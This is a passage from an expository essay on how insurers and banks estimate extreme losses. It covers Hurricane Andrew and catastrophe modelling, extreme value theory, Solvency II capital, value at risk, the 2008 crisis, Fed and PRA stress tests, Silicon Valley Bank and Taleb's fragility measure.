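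Connecticut's one exceptional year between 1961 and 1989 was 1985, when wind cost insurers 47 cents for every dollar of other losses, against a median of 5 cents. Averaged over the 29 years, the excess added 1.4% to expected losses. The record went back no further because insurers had introduced the homeowners policy only about thirty years earlier, and older policies covered different things.

Bradshaw and Homan, actuaries at ITT Hartford, objected that thirty years may not be a representative sample. Most experts thought Florida had seen much less hurricane activity in the latest thirty years than in any other such period, so prices based on those years were too low. In South Carolina, prices were too high because the record included Hurricane Hugo (1989). The procedure treated Hugo as a storm that comes every thirty years, while experts thought once a century or less often was more likely.

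To remedy this, they added an imaginary fiftieth year to the data. They took a storm of the strength that Connecticut should expect once in 50 years and used a computer model to estimate the damage it would do to the houses the company insured. The imaginary storm cost $1.37 for every dollar of other losses, and including it raised the hurricane allowance from 1.4% to 3.8%. They published this in the spring of 1992, a few months before Andrew.

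### What Andrew cost

Andrew's sustained winds reached about 165 miles an hour, and the storm left roughly a quarter of a million people homeless, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* recounts that the industry expected to pay $4 billion to $5 billion. Insurers had based their worst case for Florida on Hugo, which cost about $4 billion. Within hours of Andrew's landfall, the modelling firm now called AIR Worldwide estimated that claims could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma, writing in the firm's newsletter, recall that most of the industry was sceptical. The final figure was $15.5 billion.

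This is almost exactly what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012) that the industry tended to look at "what just happened versus what could happen".

Sources disagree about how many insurers failed. Claims Journal counts eight at first and three more the following year, and several other histories also give a total of eleven. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) counts twelve, with $400 million in unpaid claims, and FORC, an association of insurance lawyers, counts at least sixteen. Margins were also thin at insurers that survived. Fortune reports that a $4 billion loss made State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, insolvent until its parent company put in emergency capital. InsuranceNewsNet's *How Hurricane Andrew Wrecked and Rebuilt an Industry* cites a count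 by the rating agency A.M. Best of another 30 companies that lost a quarter of their surplus.

Florida's insurance industry funded a guaranty association as a backup for failed insurers, and it had worked for 21 years. By December 1992 the association had run out of money for hurricane claims, The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm* reported, because one storm had bankrupted so many of its members at once, a common-cause failure.

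Three months after Andrew, Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued that the storm had been neither a freak nor the "Big One". She judged its winds to be about as strong as Hugo's, which was probably an understatement, since meteorologists raised Andrew from Category 4 to Category 5 ten years later. But Miami had nearly four times the population of Charleston, the city Hugo struck, and Andrew cost nearly four times as much as Hugo. She warned that a severe Category 4 storm hitting Long Island and New England, as one had in 1938, could cost well over $20 billion.

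Clark's argument holds up, although she was selling hurricane models and so had a reason to alarm insurers. Wind had damaged houses in Florida many times before, but now more insured houses stood in its path. After decades of building on the coast, m/(n + m) would have understated the chance of a record insurance loss, even if the storms hadn't changed.

### Simulating storms instead of averaging claims

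After Andrew, insurers adopted methods that model the storms separately from the houses. Walters and Morin describe the approach in *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited* (1997). Meteorological records of hurricanes go back more than a hundred years, over three times as far as insurers' claims records. Modellers use the meteorological records to fit probability distributions for a storm's central pressure, size, forward speed and landfall. They draw from these distributions to build a library of more than 5,000 simulated storms, each with a probability.

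For each storm, the computer works out the wind speed in every ZIP code. Engineers supply curves that give the share of a building's value that a given wind destroys, and a last step applies the terms of the policy. The expected yearly loss on a house is

F × Σ (pₛ × V × dₛ),

where F is the number of hurricanes that reach the United States in an average year, about 1.3, pₛ is the probability that one of them is storm s, V is the insured value, and dₛ is the share of it that storm s destroys. If storms with a combined probability of 0.4% each destroy 30% of a $100,000 house, the expected loss is 1.3 × 0.004 × $30,000, or $156 a year. No claim from that house or its neighbours enters the sum. If a thousand new houses go up on the coast, the insurer can add them to the model the same day.

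By 2007 American actuaries were studying catastrophe models for their exams, using *Catastrophe Ratemaking* (Walters 2007), an adaptation of the earlier paper by Walters and Morin. The models were a large improvement because they included houses built since the last storm and storms that had not yet happened; Walters and Morin even mention a Category 5 hurricane in Maine.

They also admit that simulating thousands of storms removes the luck of which ones struck in the last thirty years but doesn't correct wrong distributions, a danger actuaries call parameter risk. The past hundred years of hurricanes may not represent the next hundred. One of their own examples treats the ends of a distribution casually. It describes the radius of maximum wind in South Florida as following a bell curve with a mean of 16.8 nautical miles and a standard deviation of 10.6, which would give about one hurricane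 in 18 a negative radius. A modeller can discard those, but very small, intense storms matter a great deal to an insurer, and a curve that needs trimming there is unlikely to give their frequency correctly.

Walters and Morin reply that insurers should address parameter risk with better inputs, since giving up on models would mean relying again on thirty years of claims. That seems right, but rival modellers choose different inputs, and insurers can choose among the modellers. According to JLC's *Insurance Industry Relies on Flawed Models to Set Rates*, a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation found that insurers picked or used models in ways that helped them argue for higher prices. Florida has had an independent commission to review hurricane models since 1995, as The Insurer's *Hurricane Andrew 30 years on* notes. The commission can catch bad practice, but it has little evidence for checking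 competent modellers who disagree about a storm nobody has seen.

### Losses outside the models

Actuaries use the term "non-modelled risk" for losses that an insurer has agreed to pay but that its models leave out. Some of these losses are side effects of an event that the models do include. Claims Journal cites a modelling firm's estimate that a repeat of Andrew would now cost $80 billion to $90 billion, and adds that non-modelled losses and more expensive litigation could bring the total to $100 billion.

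Other losses come from places or causes with no model. In the second half of 2011, floods spread over the plains north of Bangkok and filled several industrial estates, where Japanese carmakers and the makers of much of the world's hard drives had factories. Insurers paid more than $10 billion. Thailand had flooded many times before, but the big modelling firms had concentrated on American hurricanes, earthquakes and European storms, and few insurers knew how much they had covered on that flood plain. Many also owed money to companies elsewhere whose suppliers had been flooded.

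The claims that followed COVID-19 are closer to a case of a mechanism that insurers had not foreseen. Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years, and life insurers had models of how many people one might kill. The surprise came in property insurance, when governments closed shops and restaurants in 2020 and the owners claimed under business-interruption cover, which replaces income lost when a business cannot trade. Most American courts sided with the insurers, because the policies required physical damage. In Britain, many policies also covered closures due to a notifiable disease nearby, and insurers had priced this extension with local outbreaks in mind. In January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled largely for the policyholders. To find this exposure, insurers needed to read the contracts and ask what would happen if every customer claimed in the same week, because better models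 of viruses would not have revealed it.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest observation

Insurers use extreme value theory for events larger than any on record. For a wide range of distributions, the part above a high threshold u has approximately the same mathematical form, whatever the rest looks like. Given that an event exceeds u, the chance that it does so by more than y is about

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

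where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent a = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula turns into an exponential, which is a thin tail, and if ξ is negative there is a largest possible event. A statistician estimates σ and ξ from the events above the threshold and then reads off the chance of something bigger.

A rainstorm in Venezuela showed how much the method's results depend on ξ. Coles and Pericchi (2003) write in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* that before 1999, simple versions of the method, applied to daily rainfall on the coast near Caracas, had given "no particular cause for concern". In December 1999 more than 410 millimetres fell in a day, almost three times the previous record, and the floods and landslides killed many thousands of people.

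A calculation with round numbers shows how the early analyses could have been so reassuring. Suppose that the wettest day in a typical year brings 50 millimetres of rain and that the record over 50 years is 140. Fifty years of data are not enough to establish whether the tail is exponential or follows a power law, but the estimated risk of a much wetter day depends on which it is. If the tail is exponential, the chance of exceeding a given amount falls fiftyfold between 50 and 140 millimetres, and by the same factor for every further 90. A day with 410 millimetres is four such steps above 50, so it should occur about once in 50⁴ years, or roughly 6 million. If the tail follows a power law that also passes through the record, the return period is 50 × (410/140)ᵃ years, which is about 1,300 years for a = 3 and 250 years for a = 1.5.

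Coles and Pericchi re-examined the Venezuelan record to see whether the disaster had been unforeseeable. A companion paper, *A Fully Probabilistic Approach to Extreme Rainfall Modelling*, argues that methods that don't fully account for uncertainty in both the model and its predictions are bound to be too optimistic about future extremes. The remedy is to average over all the tails that fit the data reasonably well instead of choosing the single best fit. Fat tails then keep some weight even when the record slightly favours a thin one. Both papers came after the storm, when fat tails were easier to take seriously, but a planner could have followed the recommendation in 1998 without hindsight. The method also treats the exponent as unknown, which answers part of Taleb's objection that nobody can measure it well enough.

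Extreme value theory does not help with unseen mechanisms. Emil Gumbel, who pioneered its use for floods, wrote in 1941 that one has to suppose the data are homogeneous, with no systematic change of climate. More generally, the next extreme must come from the same process as the earlier ones. An insurer that fits a curve to thirty years of winter gales can estimate the size of a very bad gale, but the estimate has no bearing on hurricanes. The Venezuelan disaster came partly from several consecutive days of heavy rain, which an analysis of the wettest single days misses however carefully the statistician models the tail.

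### Capital for the worst year in 200

European law bases insurers' minimum capital on this kind of extrapolation. Under Solvency II, in force since 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Britain kept this standard in its own version of the rules, Solvency UK. Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) summarises it as capital for a 1-in-200 stress over one year. Thirty years of comparable data would include an average of 0.15 such years, so insurers almost always need a model to estimate the requirement.

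Suppose an insurer knows its 1-in-20 loss fairly well and puts it at 100. With a power-law tail, the yearly chance of a loss above x is (1/20) × (100/x)ᵃ. Setting this equal to 1/200 gives

x = 100 × 10^(1/a),

which is 215 for an exponent of 3 and 464 for an exponent of 1.5. Under a bell curve centred on zero it would be only 157. For the power laws, the a/(a − 1) rule gives the average loss in the years the standard leaves out.

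| Tail | 1-in-200 loss | Average loss in years beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 157 | 176 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 215 | 323 |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | 464 | 1,392 |

An insurer that assumes an exponent of 3 and holds 215 when the true exponent is 1.5 will exhaust its capital once in 63 years, not once in 200. Whether an insurer meets the law's precise-sounding standard therefore depends on how accurately it guesses the tail.

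The averaging that the Venezuelan papers recommend gives a better figure. If exponents of 3 and 1.5 are equally likely, the loss with a 1-in-200 chance of being exceeded is about 325. Using the midpoint, 2.25, would give 278. The difference of 47, or 17%, is a loading for uncertainty about the tail exponent. Unlike an arbitrary safety factor, this loading is calculated, but it doesn't cover causes of loss missing from the model.

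### Which hedges need a forecast?

Actuaries have always supplemented the model with other protections. They add safety margins to prices and capital, limit what each policy pays, exclude some causes of loss, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers), and look for events that would ruin the company. Some of these protections require much more foresight than others.

Walters and Morin note that insurers can use simulation to set risk loadings, which compensate them for how widely their results may vary. But a simulation measures only the variation built into it, so a loading for non-modelled risk is hard to set. An actuary who adds 20% for everything outside the model is making a forecast of the unknown, however modest, although the extra capital can pay any kind of claim.

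An insurer can use policy limits to cap its losses without forecasting storms. Suppose an insurer with $100 million of capital covers 2,000 houses in one coastal county, each for up to $200,000. The most it can lose there is $400 million, whether from wind, fire or something nobody has thought of. If it covers only 500 of those houses, its maximum loss in the county equals its capital. It still has to know which policies one event could hit together, which was Taleb's reservation about capped claims. Before Andrew, reinsurers asked their clients only for premiums by state and type of insurance, PropertyCasualty360 reports. They could not have added up the policy limits in Dade County from those figures.

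An "all-risks" policy covers everything it doesn't exclude, so the insurer has to think of a danger in advance to avoid paying for it. Many American insurers excluded viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and some now exclude AI. A "named-perils" policy covers only the causes it lists, so the customer bears any loss from a cause nobody foresaw. This protects the insurer very well without requiring a forecast, but it makes nobody else safer because it doesn't prevent the damage.

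Insurers also refuse to cover some risks. The Bank of England's *Mind the gap* lists scarce data and losses that strike many customers at once among their reasons. In effect, insurers agree with Taleb about the fourth quadrant and try to stay out of it. Since Andrew, large national companies such as Allstate and State Farm have wanted to sell less and less home insurance in Florida, according to the University of Florida's *Lee County's post-Hurricane Ian destruction*. The state set up a catastrophe fund, which repays insurers part of their hurricane losses, and the forerunner of Citizens, a public insurer. Much of the risk that private companies avoided has gone to Florida's residents, who pay for it in other ways.

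Reinsurance usually covers losses only up to a ceiling. Suppose the insurer in the capital example buys cover for losses between 20 and 215, because it believes that 215 is its 1-in-200 loss. It would pay 20 of a 215 loss but 269 of a 464 loss, because it bears the first 20 and everything above the ceiling. Choosing the ceiling therefore requires a forecast of the tail. The cover also depends on the reinsurer surviving the same disaster.

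In a reverse stress test, managers start with the insurer's failure and look for events that could cause it. The Bank of England expects insurers to do this when they assess their own capital needs. The method suits non-modelled risks better than the 1-in-200 calculation does, because managers can consider an event without estimating its probability. A manager who ran such a test in 2019 might have noticed the disease clause in thousands of restaurant policies. But managers can find only the events they can imagine, and they may dismiss those as too unlikely.

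### The Bank of England's live exercise, 2026

In most stress tests, including those for banks, the regulator tells companies the scenario beforehand. In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, tested general insurers, which cover property, liability and other non-life risks. It revealed the events only one at a time, over three weeks, and the companies had to respond as they would in a real crisis. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, list an earthquake on the American West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, European floods and a cyber attack. The test also included a slump in financial markets.

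The PRA published results on November 23. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the 25 participants, who represent more than 80% of the market, all kept the capital the law requires. The market slump did the most damage and lowered the sector's capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%. If the requirement stayed the same, that loss is about a quarter of what the rules treat as a 1-in-200-year loss. But before any rescue measures, the combined events would have pushed most participants past the limits they set for themselves.

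Reinsurance covered about 72% of the insured losses, so the participants paid about £28 of every £100 in claims themselves. If a third of the reinsurance money had not arrived, they would have paid £52, nearly twice as much. No single reinsurer carried more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event, which makes a failure on that scale less likely. But some insurers shared their cover with other companies in the same group, and it was unclear how much would be left if several of them claimed together.

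Insurers differed considerably in their estimates for the ransomware attack. They had little history to work from and relied mostly on judgement, and several could not find out which technology suppliers their customers depended on. Similarly, reinsurers before Andrew didn't know where the insured houses were.

Insurers complained about the exercise. Nafisah Hussain of the International Underwriting Association, a trade body, told Reuters that so many disasters in so short a time were "very unlikely", and some companies had to cancel staff leave. Hussain's objection is weak, since the PRA wanted to see how insurers make decisions under pressure and wasn't estimating a probability. A better criticism is that the surprises were mostly about timing. Verisk's *DyGIST 2026* (2026) records that when the PRA revealed the British windstorm, the modelling firm matched it to storms already in its catalogue.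 The participants didn't know what was coming next, but apart from the cyber attack they faced hazards they had modelled for decades.

The PRA does not plan to repeat the exercise before 2029. The exercise did not test whether parent companies could afford the help that some insurers were counting on. State Farm's home insurer survived Andrew because its parent, mainly a car insurer, still had money after the storm. But a slump in financial markets would reduce the capital of a parent and its subsidiary at the same time.

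## Banks: value at risk, the 2008 crisis and stress tests

A slump in financial markets threatens banks even more than insurers, because banks work mostly with borrowed money. If a bank holds $20 of assets for every dollar of capital, a 5% fall in the value of those assets leaves it insolvent. In the 1990s the largest banks began to summarize this danger in one number, value at risk, which they computed from recent price moves. After the 2008 crisis, supervisors put more trust in stress tests.

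### How banks compute value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. In an example from Mother Jones' *VaR and the Black Swan*, a bank has a weekly VaR of $50 million at the 99% level, so it should lose less than that in 99 weeks out of 100. Andrew Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, described the method's history in a 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. In 1989 the chairman of JP Morgan asked for a daily "4:15 Report" on how much the bank could lose if the next day went fairly badly. JP Morgan had published its method by 1996, and regulators soon adopted it.

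Schachter (1998), in *Measuring Financial Risk*, sorts VaR calculations into three kinds. Historical simulation is the easiest to follow. To calculate a one-day VaR at the 95% level from the last 100 trading days, a bank applies each day's price moves to its current holdings and ranks the 100 hypothetical results from worst to best. Five of them should be worse than the VaR, so the VaR is the sixth-largest loss.

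| | Six largest losses ($ million) | 95% VaR | Average of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 6.0, 3.5, 2.9, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Portfolio B | 60, 3.5, 2.9, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

B's worst loss is ten times A's, but the portfolios have the same VaR because the calculation ignores the size of the five largest losses. The parametric method has the same limitation. It multiplies the standard deviation of recent results by a constant, 1.645 for the 95% level under a bell curve. The third method, Monte Carlo, draws random price moves from a model.

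Traders can exploit this. *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes a regulator who requires capital against losses at the 5% level. A trade with a 4% chance of a large loss can escape the requirement. Expected shortfall, the average in the table's last column, would detect the risk in portfolio B, and international rules on trading risk have since adopted it. But it too includes only losses that are in the record or the model.

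### Taleb against Jorion

Philippe Jorion, a finance professor in California, was VaR's best-known academic defender. In *Risk2* (1996) he conceded that VaR estimates have error, but still called VaR indispensable. The error can be large enough that, in the example above, the true chance of exceeding the sixth-largest of 100 losses could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 11%.

Taleb attacked value at risk (VaR) in a Derivatives Strategy interview, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). He accepted that engineers can rely on models, because models can capture physical relationships very well, but he thought financial models rest on much stronger assumptions. Jorion answered him, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997). Both knew the estimates were imperfect, but Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to suspend it.

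One of Taleb's reasons was that people adapt to the last crisis. Bonds rose sharply when shares crashed in 1987, so traders came to expect the same in the next crash. That expectation misled many of them, including Taleb, in the smaller crash of 1989. Adding the last crash to the data therefore prepares a bank for an event that traders have already adjusted to. Taleb also predicted that bankers would use VaR to excuse their losses, telling shareholders and taxpayers that the losses came from improbable events and not from risks the bankers had failed to understand.

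Jorion's side argued that VaR would have prevented disasters such as the bankruptcy of Orange County, California, in 1994. Taleb replied that the cause was extreme borrowing, which anyone can measure without probabilities. An investor with ten dollars of assets for each dollar of capital goes bankrupt if those assets fall 10%. Taleb wanted risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without assigning probabilities. That is close to a stress test, although he later rejected most stress tests too.

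Jorion had the better case for the everyday use of VaR. If a trading desk's VaR doubles in a week, its managers should want to know why. But from the end of 1997 regulators also let banks use their own VaR models to decide how much capital to hold against market losses. For that purpose, the losses beyond the VaR threshold matter most.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares using statistical models lost between 5% and 30% in a few days, according to a study by Khandani and Lo. One Goldman Sachs fund was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

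In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare extreme daily losses would be under a bell curve. A loss of five standard deviations should occur once in about 14,000 years, and one of 25 standard deviations once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, which makes it about as likely as winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. Commentators had estimated that a 25-standard-deviation loss would occur once in 100,000 years.

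Dowd and colleagues add in a footnote that fat tails would make no practical difference, which is wrong for tails like those of many markets. Suppose losses beyond three standard deviations are as common as under the bell curve, once in 741 days, but follow a power law with an exponent of 3 from there on. A loss beyond 25 then occurs once in

741 × (25/3)³ ≈ 429,000 days,

or about 1,700 years. Several in a row would still be astonishing, so Goldman's models had probably also taken their standard deviation from a calmer period. If the true figure was five times as large, these were moves of five standard deviations, which the same power law produces about once in 14 years, and bad days tend to come together.

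Taleb had heard a similar excuse in 1998, when two partners at the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management blamed a "10 sigma" event. He replies in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that such an event is evidence against the model. Someone who starts out nearly certain of the bell curve, giving the power law above only a one-in-a-million chance, should put the chance that the bell curve is right at about one in five trillion after a single 10-standard-deviation day.

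A correct standard deviation wouldn't have been enough either. Haldane compared the years 1998 to 2007, which he called the Golden Decade, with much longer British records. The standard deviation of monthly share returns was 4.1% both in the decade and over three centuries, but kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are, was 16 times higher over the long period. Measured against the decade's data, the crash of September 1720, when the South Sea bubble burst, was a 12.7-standard-deviation event. A seller who relied on that data would have underpriced insurance against a halving of British share prices by about 90%.

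VaR did give Goldman some warning. On the day the *Financial Times* printed his remark, Viniar told the bank's risk executives to bring its VaR down from $159 million. Four days later it was $174 million. Earlier that year, Goldman's mortgage traders had exceeded three new VaR limits in three weeks. The risk managers kept raising the limit, so it offered little protection.

The much larger losses of 2008 came from American mortgages. Banks around the world held securities backed by home loans, many of them made to borrowers with poor credit. When house prices fell across the country, the securities lost much of their value, and lenders stopped financing the banks that owned them. Lehman Brothers failed in September. The insurer AIG, which had sold protection against defaults, lost more than $60 billion on those contracts. VaR models relied on a few years of data in which the prices of highly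 rated securities had been calm, so their results gave no sign of such a collapse.

Markets that had moved separately also began to fall together, so diversification protected banks less than they expected, much as a common-cause failure defeats redundancy. Including the crisis in the data raised the VaR of large British banks by almost 60% on average. In Haldane's figures, allowing for stress at other banks raised the typical estimate by a further 40%.

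The crisis fits Taleb's prediction about alibis better than his stronger 1997 claim that nothing predictable can be truly harmful. In a footnote to the IMF paper, Taleb and colleagues concede that the mortgage losses were arguably not a Black Swan, because people could in principle have foreseen them, though they were larger than almost anyone expected.

### Letting the supervisor choose the disaster

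Banks ran stress tests before 2008, but the tests were mild. Haldane recalls a meeting at which British officials asked why. A banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe result, because if the shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

Haldane wanted the authorities to set the scenarios, partly because they should be less prone to forget distant disasters. He undermines this reason in the same speech by admitting that calm periods mislead officials just as easily. In the 25 years before the crisis, the worst growth figure was −1.4%, whereas a typical 1-in-25-year result in the British record since 1857 was −3.8%. His stronger reason is that investors and supervisors can compare the results if every bank faces the same scenario.

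The US Federal Reserve stress-tested the 19 largest American banks in early 2009. In its adverse scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next, and house prices fell by more than a fifth in 2009. The banks and the supervisors estimated losses on each kind of loan, subtracted them from income and capital, and checked what would be left. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. The implied loss rate on loans, 9.1%, was higher than in the 1930s. In May the Fed published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion.

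Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later called the test one of the turning points of the crisis, because it gave investors loss estimates they could believe. The forecast was only fair, since unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than in the adverse scenario. The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise it privately, and without that promise the results might have started runs on the ten weak banks. Share prices had already been rising since March. The test probably did help, but through the combination of its loss estimates and the promised government money.

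### Two kinds of false reassurance

European supervisors published the results of their own test in July 2010. Seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Banks passed. In November Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue with the European Union and the IMF, largely because of its banks, and in December the government took control of Allied Irish. A tougher Irish test the following March found that four banks needed another €24 billion.

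The 2010 European scenario included a recession and losses on some government bonds. But it assumed that no European government would default, and the test did not cover whether banks could survive a withdrawal of funds. Irish property loans were also worse than the test allowed for. All of these dangers were visible by then, but including a government default would have shown investors that officials considered one possible, which gave supervisors a reason to leave it out. Taleb and colleagues describe a similar experience with stress tests in Iceland shortly before its banks ran out of cash.

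Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, a risk that the American stress-test scenarios of the time would have made look harmless. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds. At the end of 2022 it held $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, so accounting rules let it disregard falls in their price. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut the market value of these bonds by about 6%, or $5.5 billion. A rise of three points would cut it by about $16.5 billion, slightly more than the bank's equity.

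Interest rates rose quickly in 2022, which lowered the value of existing bonds. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed it on March 10. In the previous record run, in 2008, customers withdrew less than $20 billion from Washington Mutual over about two weeks.

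The Fed's main scenarios had centred on severe recessions with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. SVB wasn't due to take the Fed's test until 2024 anyway. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review of the failure, found that when SVB's own models showed too much interest-rate risk, the bank changed their assumptions, the kind of conduct Haldane's banker had described.

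Supervisors knew the danger of rising interest rates, which had ruined many American savings and loan associations around 1980. In February 2023 the Fed had added an exploratory scenario with higher inflation, but only for the trading positions of the very largest banks. Supervisors had left rising rates out of the scenario that determined capital.

### The American test in 2026

The Fed still builds its main scenario around past severe recessions. In it, unemployment normally rises by three to five percentage points to at least 10%, and the Fed chooses falls in other markets to match. For the latest version, Barchart's *Federal Reserve to Release 2026 Bank Stress Test Results on June 24* (2026) lists a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. The Fed also tests banks with large trading operations against a market shock and the default of their largest counterparty.

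All 32 banks passed the stress test in June. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of more than $708 billion but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in the banks' combined capital ratio. Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since a reform in 2020. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the result to a higher floor for interest rates in the scenario, which outweighed growing loan losses. If so, the banks looked safer mainly because the scenario had changed.

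The test normally affects how much capital a bank must hold. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) sets a minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, a stress capital buffer of at least 2.5%, and a surcharge for the most important banks. The buffer reflects the fall in a bank's capital ratio under stress, plus a year of dividends. If a bank's ratio fell by 1.6 points, that fall would be smaller than the buffer's 2.5% floor before dividends were added, so the scenario might not affect the bank's requirement.

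In 2025 the Fed proposed averaging stress test results over two years and opening its models and scenarios to public comment. In February 2026 it froze banks' existing stress capital buffers until 2027, so the 2026 test did not change them. According to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said the delay would let the Fed correct deficiencies in its models.

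The Fed adopted the final rules on September 30 by six votes to one. Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the public will comment on the scenarios every year. Bao's Chinese-language *Fed passes stress test reform by 6 votes to 1* (2026) adds that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects yearly swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half.

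Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If xₜ is the result in year t, the average changes from one year to the next by

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2.

When results vary independently from year to year, averaging typically halves the change. But if a new scenario reveals a serious weakness, only half of it counts in the first year.

Barr cast the dissenting vote and warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience. Banking groups, which had sued the Fed over its secrecy in 2024, replied that openness makes the test more accurate. They have a point about errors in the models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had long complained that the Fed's tests expose the whole financial system to the weaknesses of one set of models. But a bank that helps to shape the scenario can arrange its business to suit it. One change widens the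 test a little, because banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year and the Fed will count the worse result.

### Starting from the failure

Banks, like insurers, can use a reverse stress test to avoid having to choose a scenario. Managers start with a failure, such as capital below the legal minimum or too little cash to repay depositors, and work backwards to the changes in prices, defaults or withdrawals that would cause it. British regulators proposed such tests in 2008, and Haldane urged banks to test their balance sheets "to destruction".

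Taleb's calculation for the investor with ten-to-one leverage is a simple reverse stress test. SVB's managers could have done one almost as quickly. The bank had $16 billion of equity and would lose $5.5 billion for each percentage point that rates rose, so a rise of about 2.9 points would wipe out its equity. The managers would then only have had to ask whether long-term rates could rise that far, and rates had risen by more than that around 1980.

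SVB is an easy example, though, because one variable caused most of the damage. A large bank can fail through thousands of combinations of losses and withdrawals, far more than its managers could examine.

### Testing whether losses accelerate

The IMF paper by Taleb and colleagues proposes a different check, adapted from a method for finding hidden risks in option portfolios. The tester takes a stress scenario and runs it again with a slightly smaller shock and a slightly larger one. If f(x) is the loss from a shock of size x, and Δ is the step, the measure is

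H = [f(x − Δ) + f(x + Δ)]/2 − f(x).

Suppose three equally spaced shocks cause losses of 1, 2 and 7. The outer two losses average 4, and H is that average minus the middle loss, so H = 4 − 2 = 2. A positive H means that losses accelerate as shocks grow, and Taleb and colleagues call such a bank fragile. A supervisor who ran only the middle scenario would report a loss of 2, but the loss would average 4 if the shock were one step smaller or larger. With losses of 1, 2 and 3, H would be zero. When H is calculated from capital or profit instead of losses, a negative value indicates fragility.

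The calculation doesn't require a probability for any of the shocks, and it can work even if the model is biased. An inaccurate tape measure gives the wrong height for a child, but it still shows whether the child is growing. This holds only if the model's error doesn't change direction as the shock gets larger.

One reason losses accelerate is that large, fast sales push prices down. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader had secretly bought about $70 billion of stock-index futures. The bank sold them within three days, which drove prices down, and it lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of $7 billion over several weeks would have cost far less in total.

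They tried the method on 12 large American banks. The central scenario was five years of almost no growth, and the variations made the economy three percentage points larger or smaller by the end.

| | Change in capital ratio, central scenario | Further change if growth is worse | Further change if growth is better | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 3 | −8.5 points | −4.0 | +2.3 | −0.86 |
| Bank 6 | −15.1 points | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.03 |

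An ordinary stress test ranks Bank 6 as the second most vulnerable of the 12 banks and Bank 3 as the seventh, but Bank 3 is the most fragile when the banks are ranked by sensitivity to growth. The ranking by sensitivity is useful to a supervisor who doubts the test's scenario, but it can't replace the ordinary ranking, because a bank that loses 15 points of capital is in deep trouble even if its losses mount steadily.

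The test also depends on which variables the tester changes. Taleb and colleagues varied economic growth, credit growth, loan losses and two kinds of income. A bank like SVB could have passed comfortably, because they did not vary interest rates. The method also misses a sudden jump in losses beyond the largest shock tested. If losses run 1, 2, 3 and then 100, a tester who stops at the third shock finds nothing wrong. Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the test with shocks of other sizes, but admit that there is no obvious point to stop.

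Even adding interest rates to the list might not have exposed SVB. Rises of one, two and three points would have cost it roughly $5.5 billion, $11 billion and $16.5 billion on its bonds. These losses grow in equal steps, so H is zero. The acceleration came from depositors, who withdrew $42 billion in a day once they doubted the bank, and the test would have shown it only if the model had included their reaction.

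## Fukushima Daiichi, 2011: tsunami records, shared flooding and foreseeability

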